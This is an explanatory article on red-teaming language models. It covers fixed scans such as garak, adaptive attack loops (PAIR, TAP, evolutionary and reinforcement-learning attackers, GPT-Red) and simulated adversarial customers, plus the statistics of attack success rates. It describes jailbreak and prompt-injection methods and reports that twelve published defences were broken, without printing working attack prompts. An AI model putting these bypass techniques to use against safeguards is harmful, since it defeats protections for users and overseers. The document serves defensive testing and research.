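# Red-teaming language models with fixed scans, adaptive attacks and simulated adversarial users

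## What red-teaming measures, and three ways to produce the tests

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it misbehave, so that its developers can fix the fault before someone else finds it. The misbehaviour may be an insult, a leaked phone number, instructions for a weapon or, where the model can operate software, an unauthorised payment. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe red-teaming as both attacking the model, by hand or automatically, and then changing it so that it stops producing the misbehaviour the attacks elicited.

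The term "red-teaming" comes from military war-gaming, where a red team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. Cybersecurity teams later borrowed the idea and staged break-ins on their own systems. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and argues that, because of it, people who test language models still tend to picture harm as the work of a hostile actor and pay less attention to the trouble that ordinary users run into.

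People had attacked chatbots by hand before 2022, but two projects that year set the pattern for much of what followed. In February, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used one model to write tests for another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They generated half a million opening questions and put them to a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. A classifier trained to recognise offensive text flagged 3.7% of the replies, 18,444 in all. The team then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive, and the share rose above 40%. The new questions were less varied, however, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible so often drew an offensive reply.

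Later that year, Ganguli and his colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack several kinds of model in open-ended conversations. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the total. The researchers let the crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend.

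### Attacker, target and judge

Both projects have the same three parts. An attacker produces the test inputs, a target answers them, and a judge decides whether the target failed. In DeepMind's project, the attacker was a model and the judge was a classifier. In Anthropic's, crowdworkers were the attackers and rated their own success from 0 to 4.

The running example is a shop's customer-support assistant, a language model that chats with customers, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The shop's written policy forbids refunds after the return window has closed, refunds larger than the price paid, and refunds on another customer's order. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which presents a platform for red-teaming AI agents, includes all three in its risk categories for customer service. The attacker is the person or program that plays the customer. The judge can be a short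 program that checks the shop's database after the conversation for a refund that the policy forbids. Such a program is hard to fool with words, though it would miss an assistant that issues no refund but promises the customer one under an invented 90-day return window.

Red-teaming targets the whole assistant, meaning the model together with its instructions, policy, tools and settings, so results for one application tell us little about another that runs on the same model. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on customer-service agents in two simulated businesses. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attacker obtained a forbidden action in 70% of trials at an airline with complicated rules about cancellations and changes, but in only 6.7% at a shop where the rule under test was to authenticate the customer before doing anything sensitive.

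### Attack success rate

Testers usually condense the outcome into an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as failures of the target. For n attempts with inputs x₁ to xₙ,

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(xᵢ); xᵢ)

where L(xᵢ) is the target's response to input xᵢ, and J, the judge, returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In a test that runs over many turns, the whole conversation takes the place of the single response. The measure is nearly universal. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found it in 66 of them.

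Changing any of the three parts of the formula changes the result. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows the effect of attacker and target. Its test bed is close to the refund example, with a retail assistant that has 33 tools, a written policy and a database. A second model plays a customer who wants something the policy forbids. In the naive version, this model gets its objective and the facts of the case and has to work out its own way of persuading the assistant. In the scenario-built version, it also gets a story, a persona and a series of tactics to try when the assistant resists. The tasks and the judge are the same in both versions.

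| Target | Naive simulated user | Scenario-built simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.76% | 28.19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.99% | 42.48% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.26% | 33.56% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 22.22% | 35.95% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22.88% | 48.37% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.76% | 47.06% |

Every target does worse against the better-prepared customer, and the ranking changes. DeepSeek-V3.2 comes second against the naive user but fourth against the better-prepared one, so a shop might choose a different model depending on which column it used. The judge records a failure if the assistant takes a forbidden action, such as an improper refund, or if the database does not end up in the state that correct handling would have produced. An assistant that resists the manipulation but then refuses the customer's legitimate fallback request therefore also fails. Nakash and his colleagues count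 only the forbidden action, which is one reason their 70% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

Wan and colleagues ran several judges on identical text. On 520 replies from Llama 3, one widely used classifier gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%.

The result of the formula also depends on what counts as one attempt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can fail on one try and succeed on the next. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) therefore proposes running each attack several times and calculating its individual success rate. Other researchers also run an attack many times but count it as a success if any run works, which gives a very different number. If an input has probability p of succeeding on one try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is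 98% when p is 1% and K is 392.

The figure of 392 comes from a paper's comparison of two attacks, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined. The new attack had scored 89% against 31% for an established one, but it had drawn 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the established attack had drawn one. A success rate is close to meaningless without the number of tries, because repetition alone can raise it. To measure that effect, Chouldechova and her colleagues sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model with no attack method, sampling 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

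### Three ways to produce the tests

The attacker's inputs can come from a script, from a search or from a model playing a customer. These are the three tiers.

For the refund assistant, a fixed scan would be a file of, say, 300 refund requests that the tester wrote beforehand: some plainly ineligible, some in which the customer claims a manager already agreed, and some about another person's order. A program sends each request in a fresh conversation and counts the forbidden refunds. It sends the same 300 requests, word for word, to next month's version of the assistant. Much of garak, an open-source scanner, works this way.

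An adaptive attack starts with one such request and uses the assistant's reply to decide what to try next. If the assistant refuses, the attacking program rewrites the request and tries again, building on the versions that came closest to getting a refund, until it gets one or uses up its budget. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, describe the usual setup as a loop in which one model writes the attack, another evaluates the exchange, and the first uses that evaluation to guide its next attempt.

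A simulated user is a model given a persona, a goal and a situation, such as a customer who is determined to get a refund for headphones that broke two weeks after the return window closed. The model opens the conversation, answers the assistant's questions, and argues until it gets the refund or gives up.

Simulated users and adaptive attacks both react to the target, but they differ mainly in what happens after a mistake. An adaptive attack can discard a failed conversation and use what it learned in a new one, as often as the budget allows. A simulated user has to continue the same conversation, with an assistant that the mistake may have made more likely to refuse. Some methods share features of both. Crescendo, for instance, holds a multi-turn conversation and escalates step by step from harmless questions, using the target's earlier answers, but it needs no persona or set of circumstances.

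Many tools contain more than one of these types of method. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes tests with a harness named ARES, which applies eight strategies to expand 808 seed prompts into about 15,000. The simplest strategy asks for the forbidden thing directly. The most advanced is a version of Crescendo in which a model writes every turn, for up to 20 turns. Pooling the results into a single percentage would average those of a fixed scan with those of an adaptive attack.

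### Reacting to the target and resembling real use

The tiers differ in adaptivity and realism. Adaptivity is whether the inputs depend on how the target has answered. Realism is whether the test conversations resemble those the target will have in use. A test can have one property without the other, so a higher tier is not necessarily more realistic.

Some of the most adaptive attacks look nothing like what a person would type. In gradient-based search, a program uses the internal workings of an open model to adjust a string of characters over hundreds of steps, keeping the changes that bring the model closer to complying. Purpura and colleagues describe the resulting strings as devoid of meaning and say defenders commonly block them with filters that flag improbable text. Such a string might well work on the refund assistant, and its owner would want to know, but no customer with broken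 headphones would type one. A fixed scan made of old customer emails would have realistic wording but could not adapt to the assistant's answers.

Perez and his colleagues wanted their tests in ordinary language so that the failures they found would be ones users might meet. Fluent wording doesn't guarantee that a set of tests resembles what users ask, though. A real user could have written any one of their "invisible" questions, but no population of users would include that word in 78% of its questions.

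Researchers can also vary how much a simulated user adapts while keeping its character the same. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tests chatbots in mental-health conversations with a simulated patient that has two modes. In one, the patient follows a planned course of rising distress whatever the chatbot replies. In the other, a planning model reads each reply and steers the patient's next message towards weaknesses the chatbot has already shown.

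A test's realism also depends on what the attacker knows. The attacker built by Nakash and colleagues reads the airline's full policy document and plans around it, including which true facts to leave out. The simulated customers of Hashemi Rad and colleagues see only the assistant's replies, not the policy, instructions or list of tools. Most real customers are in the same position, though a dishonest employee would know more.

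Adaptive attacks can lead to different conclusions from fixed tests, and there was a sign of this as early as 2022. Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed inputs had suggested that a model became safer when its prompt included examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. But when Ganguli's crowdworkers attacked such models live, the models were not significantly harder to break than those without the examples.

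### Three questions a tester may ask

Which tier suits the shop depends on what it wants to find out. If it has changed the assistant's instructions and wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, both versions should face the same inputs and the same judge. A fixed scan provides this most directly. Keeping the inputs the same matters more here than using the cleverest ones available. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building such a scan from freer exploration, in which testers or automated attackers look for failures. A selection of the successful attacks then joins the tests that every later version must pass.

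Or the shop may fear organised fraud and ask whether a determined attacker can break the assistant at all. One forbidden refund is enough to show that it can be done. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an existence proof, which is informative without a success rate. Counting the best of many tries is reasonable here because a fraudster can also keep trying, though it is misleading when one method gets more tries than another. NIST, the US standards agency, drew similar lessons from its tests of agent hijacking, in which attackers take control of an AI agent. It concluded that evaluations need to adapt and that trying each attack several times may give more realistic results. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because it shows only that this attacker failed within this budget, and the attacker may have been weak. On Nakash and colleagues' airline tasks,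 a well-known stock jailbreak prompt succeeded in 35% of trials and a simulated user without a strategy in 42.5%, half or a little more of the policy-reading attacker's rate against the same agent. Those rates rest on only 20 scenarios with four runs each, but the gap is wide.

How often the assistant will fail in ordinary use depends as much on the mix of conversations as on their content. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a success rate estimates something about a whole population of requests, so the tester has to say which population. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, whose success rate can mislead if the test inputs have nothing to do with banking. Even relevant inputs can mislead if the mix is unrealistic. Every simulated customer in the table above wants something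 the policy forbids, whereas only some of a real shop's customers do, and neither column shows how many.

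## Fixed scans: how a scripted test set is built and run

A tester could run a fixed scan by copying and pasting prompts from a spreadsheet, but a scanner is faster and keeps a record. One such scanner is NVIDIA's garak, short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. NVIDIA's page *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists the current version as 0.18.0, with more than 190 individual tests, called probes. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare the scanner to Nmap, a program that finds the machines on a network by sending out packets and analysing what comes back.

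### A garak scan, step by step

The scan starts by connecting to the target through a generator, which is the term in garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* for the code that sends a prompt to the target and returns the reply. The generator also handles tasks such as logging in and waiting when the service is busy. Since garak only needs to send and receive text, the target can be a bare model or a whole application. The shop from the refund example could connect its assistant through an ordinary web interface.

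The probes come next. Each supplies prompts meant to cause one kind of failure. Some send widely circulated role-play prompts that tell the model to act as a character without rules. Others ask for programming help to test whether the model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, since a criminal could then create one under that name. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt because a model's replies vary.

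A buff can alter a prompt before it is sent, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it, encoding it or putting it in lower case. Buffs produce more test prompts from a small set without anyone writing new ones. The scan is still fixed as long as the alterations don't depend on the target's replies. The tester should save the altered prompts, though, since a paraphrasing model may produce different wording next time.

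Detectors then label the replies. The simplest search for keywords, such as the phrases a model uses to announce that it has taken on the forbidden character. Others are classifiers trained to recognise, for example, toxic language. The detector for invented packages looks up each name in a public package index. Derczynski and colleagues warn that a keyword detector recognises only one known problem, and any detector's mistakes carry over into the score. garak normally runs one probe at a time and applies the detectors specified for that probe to the replies, so several detectors may label the same text.

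If the shop ran only the stock probes, it would learn whether its assistant reveals its instructions or is vulnerable to well-known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse), but it would learn little about late refunds. To test those, it would have to write a probe containing its 300 requests and a detector that checks the orders database, much as the package detector checks the package index.

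NVIDIA has begun to adapt garak's scans to what a particular application should and shouldn't do. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, still experimental in July 2026, separates the technique, such as a role-play, from the behaviour it is meant to provoke, so the tester can combine one technique with many behaviours. The design also calls for checking whether the target shows the behaviour without an attack. If a shop's AI assistant gives late refunds to anyone who asks politely, getting one through a role-play isn't evidence that the role-play worked.

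### Reading the report

At the end of a run, garak writes a summary page, a log of the failures, and a full log of prompts, replies and labels. In the example from garak's *reading the results*, 17 of 20 replies pass, so the failure rate is 15%.

To allow for repeated tries, garak's *Reporting* adds a measure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt is a failure. If c of a prompt's n replies are failures, the standard estimate is

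hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. garak averages the result over all prompts. Suppose that each of five refund requests obtains the refund once in five tries. The ordinary success rate is 20%, and so is hit@1, but hit@5 is 100%, because a customer who tried five times would have got the money whichever request they used.

garak also grades each result from 1 to 5 in two ways, by the pass rate itself and by how it compares with a reference group of recent models. The comparison is a Z-score, the target's pass rate minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. As garak's *Calibration* points out, a target can get an excellent Z-score and still fail often, if the other models fail often too. Scores from different probes have no common scale, and in garak's *FAQ* the developers rule out any meaningful comparison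 between them.

Some of garak's probes adapt to the target instead of following a fixed script. Derczynski and colleagues argued in 2024 that following a set plan makes an audit brittle and limits how much of the model's input space it can reach. They included a probe in which a second model converses with the target and writes new attacks in response. NVIDIA now describes garak as a combination of static, dynamic and adaptive probes. The GOAT probe, for example, plans each message from the target's last reply, for up to five turns by default. It runs only if the tester selects it by name. A tester who wants a strictly fixed scan needs to check which probes the run includes.

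### Public and private test sets

Researchers and industry bodies also maintain test sets independent of any one scanner. Three of the best known are HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, and AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reviews all three and adds a new test built on AILuminate. The sets differ in how much they hold constant.

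| Test set | What stays the same | What varies | Who can read the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful goals, response classifier | Attack method, target | Anyone |
| JailbreakBench | Goals, assumptions about the attacker, judge | Attack method, target | Anyone |
| AILuminate safety test | More than 24,000 prompts per language, judge, grading | Target | Practice set public, official set private |
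| MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0 | 264 starting prompts, attacks, judge | Target | Authorised reviewers |

HarmBench and JailbreakBench fix the attacker's goals but not the wording of the prompts, so that researchers can compare attack methods on the same goals. A tester can send the goals word for word as a fixed scan or use them as the starting point for an adaptive attack, as garak's GOAT probe does with goals from JailbreakBench. AILuminate also fixes the wording, so only the system being tested changes.

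HarmBench and JailbreakBench remain reference points in 2026, but some of the material around them is old. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a review of safety tests and their code, counts 1,803 replies in JailbreakBench's public store of attack results. All of them come from Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and 940 are labeled as successful jailbreaks. Anyone can download these replies, including people collecting text to train a model.

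The MLCommons test is newer, and its attacks are secret. Maple and colleagues chose 24 starting prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm and put them to eight open-weight models, meaning models whose files anyone can download and run. They sent the prompts as they stood, then rewrote them with known jailbreak techniques and sent them again. Their main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

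The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% before the attacks to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models, with 31 billion parameters or fewer, had an average gap of about 21 points. Reporting only the 18.65% attack success rate would have hidden that the rate before the attacks was already more than half as high.

### Scale's test of cyber misuse

In September 2026, the data company Scale AI used a fixed set of 1,849 prompts to compare how readily six models would help a hacker. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli published the results in November in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026). The prompts are single messages written by people, and they cover eight kinds of attacker capability, from scouting a network to stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it served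 attack rather than defence and was specific enough to act on.

The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

A fixed set suits this kind of question. All six models received the same prompts, so none had an easier test or a less persistent attacker. A few misjudged replies could not explain the difference, since 44% of 1,849 is more than 800 violations and 1% is fewer than 19. The team could also decide in advance how to spread its prompts over skills and tactics, whereas the question-writing model that Perez and colleagues trained drifted towards repeating a single word across its questions.

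The result covers only a model's replies to single messages. Oathout and colleagues recommend also testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, because attackers use models that way. A model that refuses all 1,849 messages might still build a harmful tool through an hour of small, innocent-looking tasks.

### Comparing two versions

Testing both versions on the same inputs also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old refund assistant fails on 40 of the shop's 300 requests and the new one on 55. If the shop had tested each version on a different set of 300, a standard test of the difference between 13.3% and 18.3% would give a value of 2.8, below the conventional threshold of 3.84, so the shop could not rule out chance.

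But the shop knows how each version did on each request. Say both versions fail on the same 30. Those requests reveal nothing about the change, and neither do the ones that both pass. What is left is 10 requests on which only the old version fails and 25 on which only the new one does. McNemar's test uses just these two counts, b and c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (10 − 25)² / 35 ≈ 6.4

That is well above 3.84, so the new version is very probably worse on these requests. The shop's developers can start with the list of 25 requests that the new version handles worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) used the same test to compare ten guardrail models, classifiers that screen requests before they reach a chatbot.

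For the comparison to work, the rest of the test has to stay the same too. garak can produce a single overall score, which garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* advises comparing only between runs with the same garak version and configuration. An unchanged target will most likely get a worse score from a later version. garak prints a checksum with the score so that users can spot a mismatch. The Z-scores also shift whenever the developers update the reference group, even if the target does not change. A shop that updates its scanner and its assistant in the same month won't know which update changed the score.

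### How a fixed set ages

A fixed set works best when it is new, because once its prompts are public, they can end up in developers' training data. The clearest recent evidence comes from tests of ability rather than safety. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models that have had only the first and largest stage of training). It gave them questions from 20 public benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers gave no credit for questions a model could recite, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four.

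This shows that public test sets get into training data, but not how that affects the results of a safety test, which has no answer key to memorise. A leaked jailbreak prompt improves a model's score only if training teaches the model to refuse it.

Young's study comes closer. His test prompts included JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, other public collections, and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guardrail model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was just 6.5 points. Young suspects that the public prompts had been in the training data. That may well explain part of the gap, but the new prompts also differ in style. Many present a harmful request as academic research or company business, which could make them harder for any classifier. A fairer test would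 use new prompts written in the same style as the public ones.

Developers can also patch a known wording on purpose, with extra training or a filter. Maple and colleagues note that some developers may train a model to recognise the signs of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when the underlying request is harmless. In their test, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Such training would explain this result, but so would real robustness, a failure to understand the rewritten prompts, or errors by the judge. A model that has learned to reject one disguise may still comply when a request is disguised differently, which is why some defences pass fixed tests and then fail against adaptive attacks.

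A fixed test set becomes less informative as violation counts approach zero. The two best models on Scale's test set each produced fewer than 19 violations, so the set is of little use for comparing them or measuring safety improvements in their successors. The two models may still differ a great deal on harder prompts.

If the refund assistant passes all 300 requests, the shop has shown only that those wordings failed to get a refund on the day of the test. The result doesn't put a statistical limit on the failure rate for other requests, because someone at the shop made up the 300 rather than drawing them at random from a larger population. With a random sample from a large population, the shop could be 95% confident that the failure rate in that population was below about 1%, because an assistant that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 requests only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰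 ≈ 0.05). *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of three small open-weight models, also cautions against treating a low score from one judge as a guarantee of safety.

### Keeping a set useful

The most direct remedy is to keep the prompts private. AILuminate has a public set for practice and a private one for the official grade. For the jailbreak test, MLCommons goes further and withholds the prompts, templates and code, to stop developers from training on them and to avoid handing out working attacks. This means outsiders can't repeat the test or judge whether the prompts are good. Maple and colleagues offer authorised auditors controlled access to the evidence, but the only such review they could report at publication was one member organisation's check of the attacks.

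Another remedy is to renew the test set. Maple and colleagues mention JBDistill, which regenerates its prompts, and SORRY-Bench, which controls access to its data and numbers the versions. Scores from before and after a renewal aren't directly comparable, because a change may come from the new prompts rather than the model. A tester can measure the effect of the new prompts by running the old and new sets on the same version of the target.

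The shop has an advantage over a public benchmark because its 300 requests are unpublished. A more likely problem is that developers who see every failed request will fix the assistant only for those exact words. The shop could give them 200 requests to work with and hold back the other 100. If the next version improves on the 200 but not on the 100, the developers have probably fixed the responses to specific wordings without fixing the underlying fault.

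## Adaptive attacks: searching for failures and steering towards the weakest area

If the shop's developers have fixed the assistant only for the wordings in the 300 requests, a customer can still get a forbidden refund by using a different wording. An adaptive attack searches for that wording, which involves deciding how to change a request that didn't work and which kind of assistant failure to target with the remaining budget.

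### The loop

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update. Against the refund assistant, the program might propose eight versions of a late refund request and send each one. It then scores the replies, with a flat refusal near the bottom of the scale, an offer to ask a supervisor somewhere in the middle, and an issued refund at the top. It selects the versions that scored best and updates whatever guides the next proposals, such as the list of past attempts given to a rewriting model.

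The search depends heavily on how the program scores each attempt. If the score records only whether the assistant issued a refund, nearly every early attempt scores zero, and the program can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless try. Nasr and colleagues point out that the search then becomes little better than random guessing. In their search, a critic model therefore rates each attempt from 1 to 10, and the rewriting model also receives the text of the target's replies.

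But partial credit also lets an attacker raise its score without getting closer to a real failure. In one of their experiments, the attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. The researchers learned nothing about the defence from this, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

The loop also depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with the model's files can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the output. Some services reveal only the probabilities of the words the model might produce. Most reveal only the finished reply, which is all the shop's customers see.

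### From rewriting models to people

The simplest version uses a single model to rewrite the request. PAIR, a method from 2023, does this in one chain of rewrites. TAP, from the same year, turns the chain into a tree. It makes several rewrites of each attempt, drops the ones that score badly or drift off topic, and branches again from the rest. This keeps several ideas going, where a chain can use up its budget refining a poor one, but it takes many more queries. The extra branches don't always help. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on the same harmful goals. Each succeeded on 60% of them against Llama-3.1-70B, while against GPT-4o TAP succeeded on 66% and PAIR on 53%.

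An evolutionary search keeps a larger pool of attempts. Nasr and colleagues' version picks a few of these, some at random and some for their high scores, and shows them to a rewriting model with their scores and the target's replies. The model writes eight new candidates, and the program scores them and adds the promising ones to the pool. Each search could use up to 800 queries, but most levelled off after 100 to 200.

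Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself, whereas the methods above change only the text it reads. In the version that Nasr and colleagues used, the attacker goes through 32 sessions per case. In each session it makes five attempts, seeing the result of each before writing the next, and the best of the five scores counts. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write what it wrote in the high-scoring sessions.

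Gradient-based search follows the same loop. One well-known version takes 500 steps, with 512 queries per step, to tune a string of just 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Nasr and colleagues still consider such methods unreliable for language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

People follow the same steps when they try a wording, see how the model responds and build on the attempt that came closest to causing a failure. They are slower than a program but can change their whole approach after a single reply.

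### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported the results of running these attacks on 12 published defences. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it do what the attacker wants instead of what its user asked.

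Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. They had usually tested each defence against a fixed set of known attacks, or with a general-purpose search that was not tailored to how it worked. Nasr and colleagues instead chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
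| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
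| Protect AI | Screens text with a classifier | About 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 94% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a classifier | About 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a hidden task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

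The contrast with static tests is sharpest for the two defences at the top of the table. The fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo, a public test for AI agents, had success rates as low as 1% against them, while the evolutionary search had rates above 95%.

Both figures depend on which model the defence protects. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on a Llama model that its makers had already trained to resist injections, and the search succeeded there in 99% of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded in 28% of cases with Spotlighting and 21% with Prompt Sandwiching. The search succeeded less often on GPT-5 Mini, in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching.

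The GPT-5 Mini results also show how a fixed attack can make a defence look better than it is. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, while the search broke the undefended model in 75% of cases. A developer who added a useless filter and ran the fixed attack would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the filter. To find out whether a defence helps, a tester needs an attack that succeeds when the defence is absent.

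Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote injections one at a time, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it read them, and earned more points for shorter successful injections. They broke all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

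That comparison favours the people, since it sets one run of the search against everyone who tried. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, and the search beat the other two. Most individual submissions also failed. Against one setting of GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded, though even that rate can be enough for a defence to count as broken.

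Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence is not robust if any version of the loop beats it. However, they left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because injected instructions can't change the plan and the attack would have failed by design in most of the scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks. The shop's assistant, for example, has to read the customer's message before it can decide what to do.

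Nasr and colleagues still see some value in the classifiers that failed, as a way to block unsophisticated attacks. But classifiers can interfere with ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks without a defence and only 39% with the Protect AI classifier.

### Attackers trained for the job

In 2026, researchers put more effort into training the attacker before the test. It can then start with approaches that tend to work and still adapt to the target.

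*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a method from Microsoft. The attacker holds a conversation of up to five turns and reads each reply before writing its next message. A judge model scores every turn on how far the reply serves the harmful goal. It also scores the attacker's messages on whether they stick to the goal, follow the assigned strategy and build on one another. Without that extra score, the attacker would learn very little early in training, when almost every attack fails.

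Training compares several attempts at the same goal. If attempt g gets reward r_g, the method calculates its advantage as

A_g = (r_g − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Attempts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. An attack on a hard goal can therefore earn a large advantage with a modest reward, as long as it did better than the other attempts. AdvGRPO does this calculation separately for each type of score before combining them, so that a score with a wide spread doesn't drown out the others.

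A 14-billion-parameter attacker trained this way against GPT-4.1 succeeded against that model on 90% and 91% of the goals in two test sets. Without this training, the same attacker model with the same instructions succeeded on about 60%. Against three smaller models it had not trained against, the trained attacker succeeded between 82% and 93% of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried attacker models whose safety training had been removed. Most did badly, and one succeeded on only 11% to 14% of the goals, so not refusing to write attacks evidently doesn't make a model good at writing them.

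SEMA is also a trained attacker, but it writes all its turns in advance, without seeing any replies. It scored 92.5% on the first test set, slightly better than AdvGRPO, and 84.5% on the second, somewhat worse. Both attackers had trained on goals from the first set. SEMA adapted to targets during training, but its finished attacks are scripts, and they work about as well as AdvGRPO's on familiar kinds of goal. Reading the replies seems to help more when the goals are new, though comparing only two methods is weak evidence for this.

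#### GPT-Red

The largest project of this kind is OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models with prompt injections and jailbreaks and is kept for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it from GPT-5.5 with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model.

In a typical training round, GPT-Red gets a goal, such as leaking a password, and one place where it may write, such as the body of an email that the target will read. It can test drafts on the target. After each test, it gets back what the target did, along with comments from judge models, and can edit the draft or write code to generate variants. The reward depends on whether the final version it submits works, and the trial runs don't count. An attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker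 couldn't reach, gets no reward.

The targets train alongside GPT-Red, an arrangement called self-play. They earn rewards for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task, so a target can't do well by refusing everything. As the targets improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

Testing drafts one after another also makes better use of a fixed number of queries. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker the same number of queries either as independent tries or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The attacker succeeded more often with the sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

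OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that with GPT-5.1 as the target, the attacker succeeded on 84% of the scenarios in a replica of an earlier injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This doesn't necessarily reverse the result of the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, because they counted a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, while Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates. Part of the gap between GPT-Red and the humans also comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without querying the target, and much better when it could query it. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

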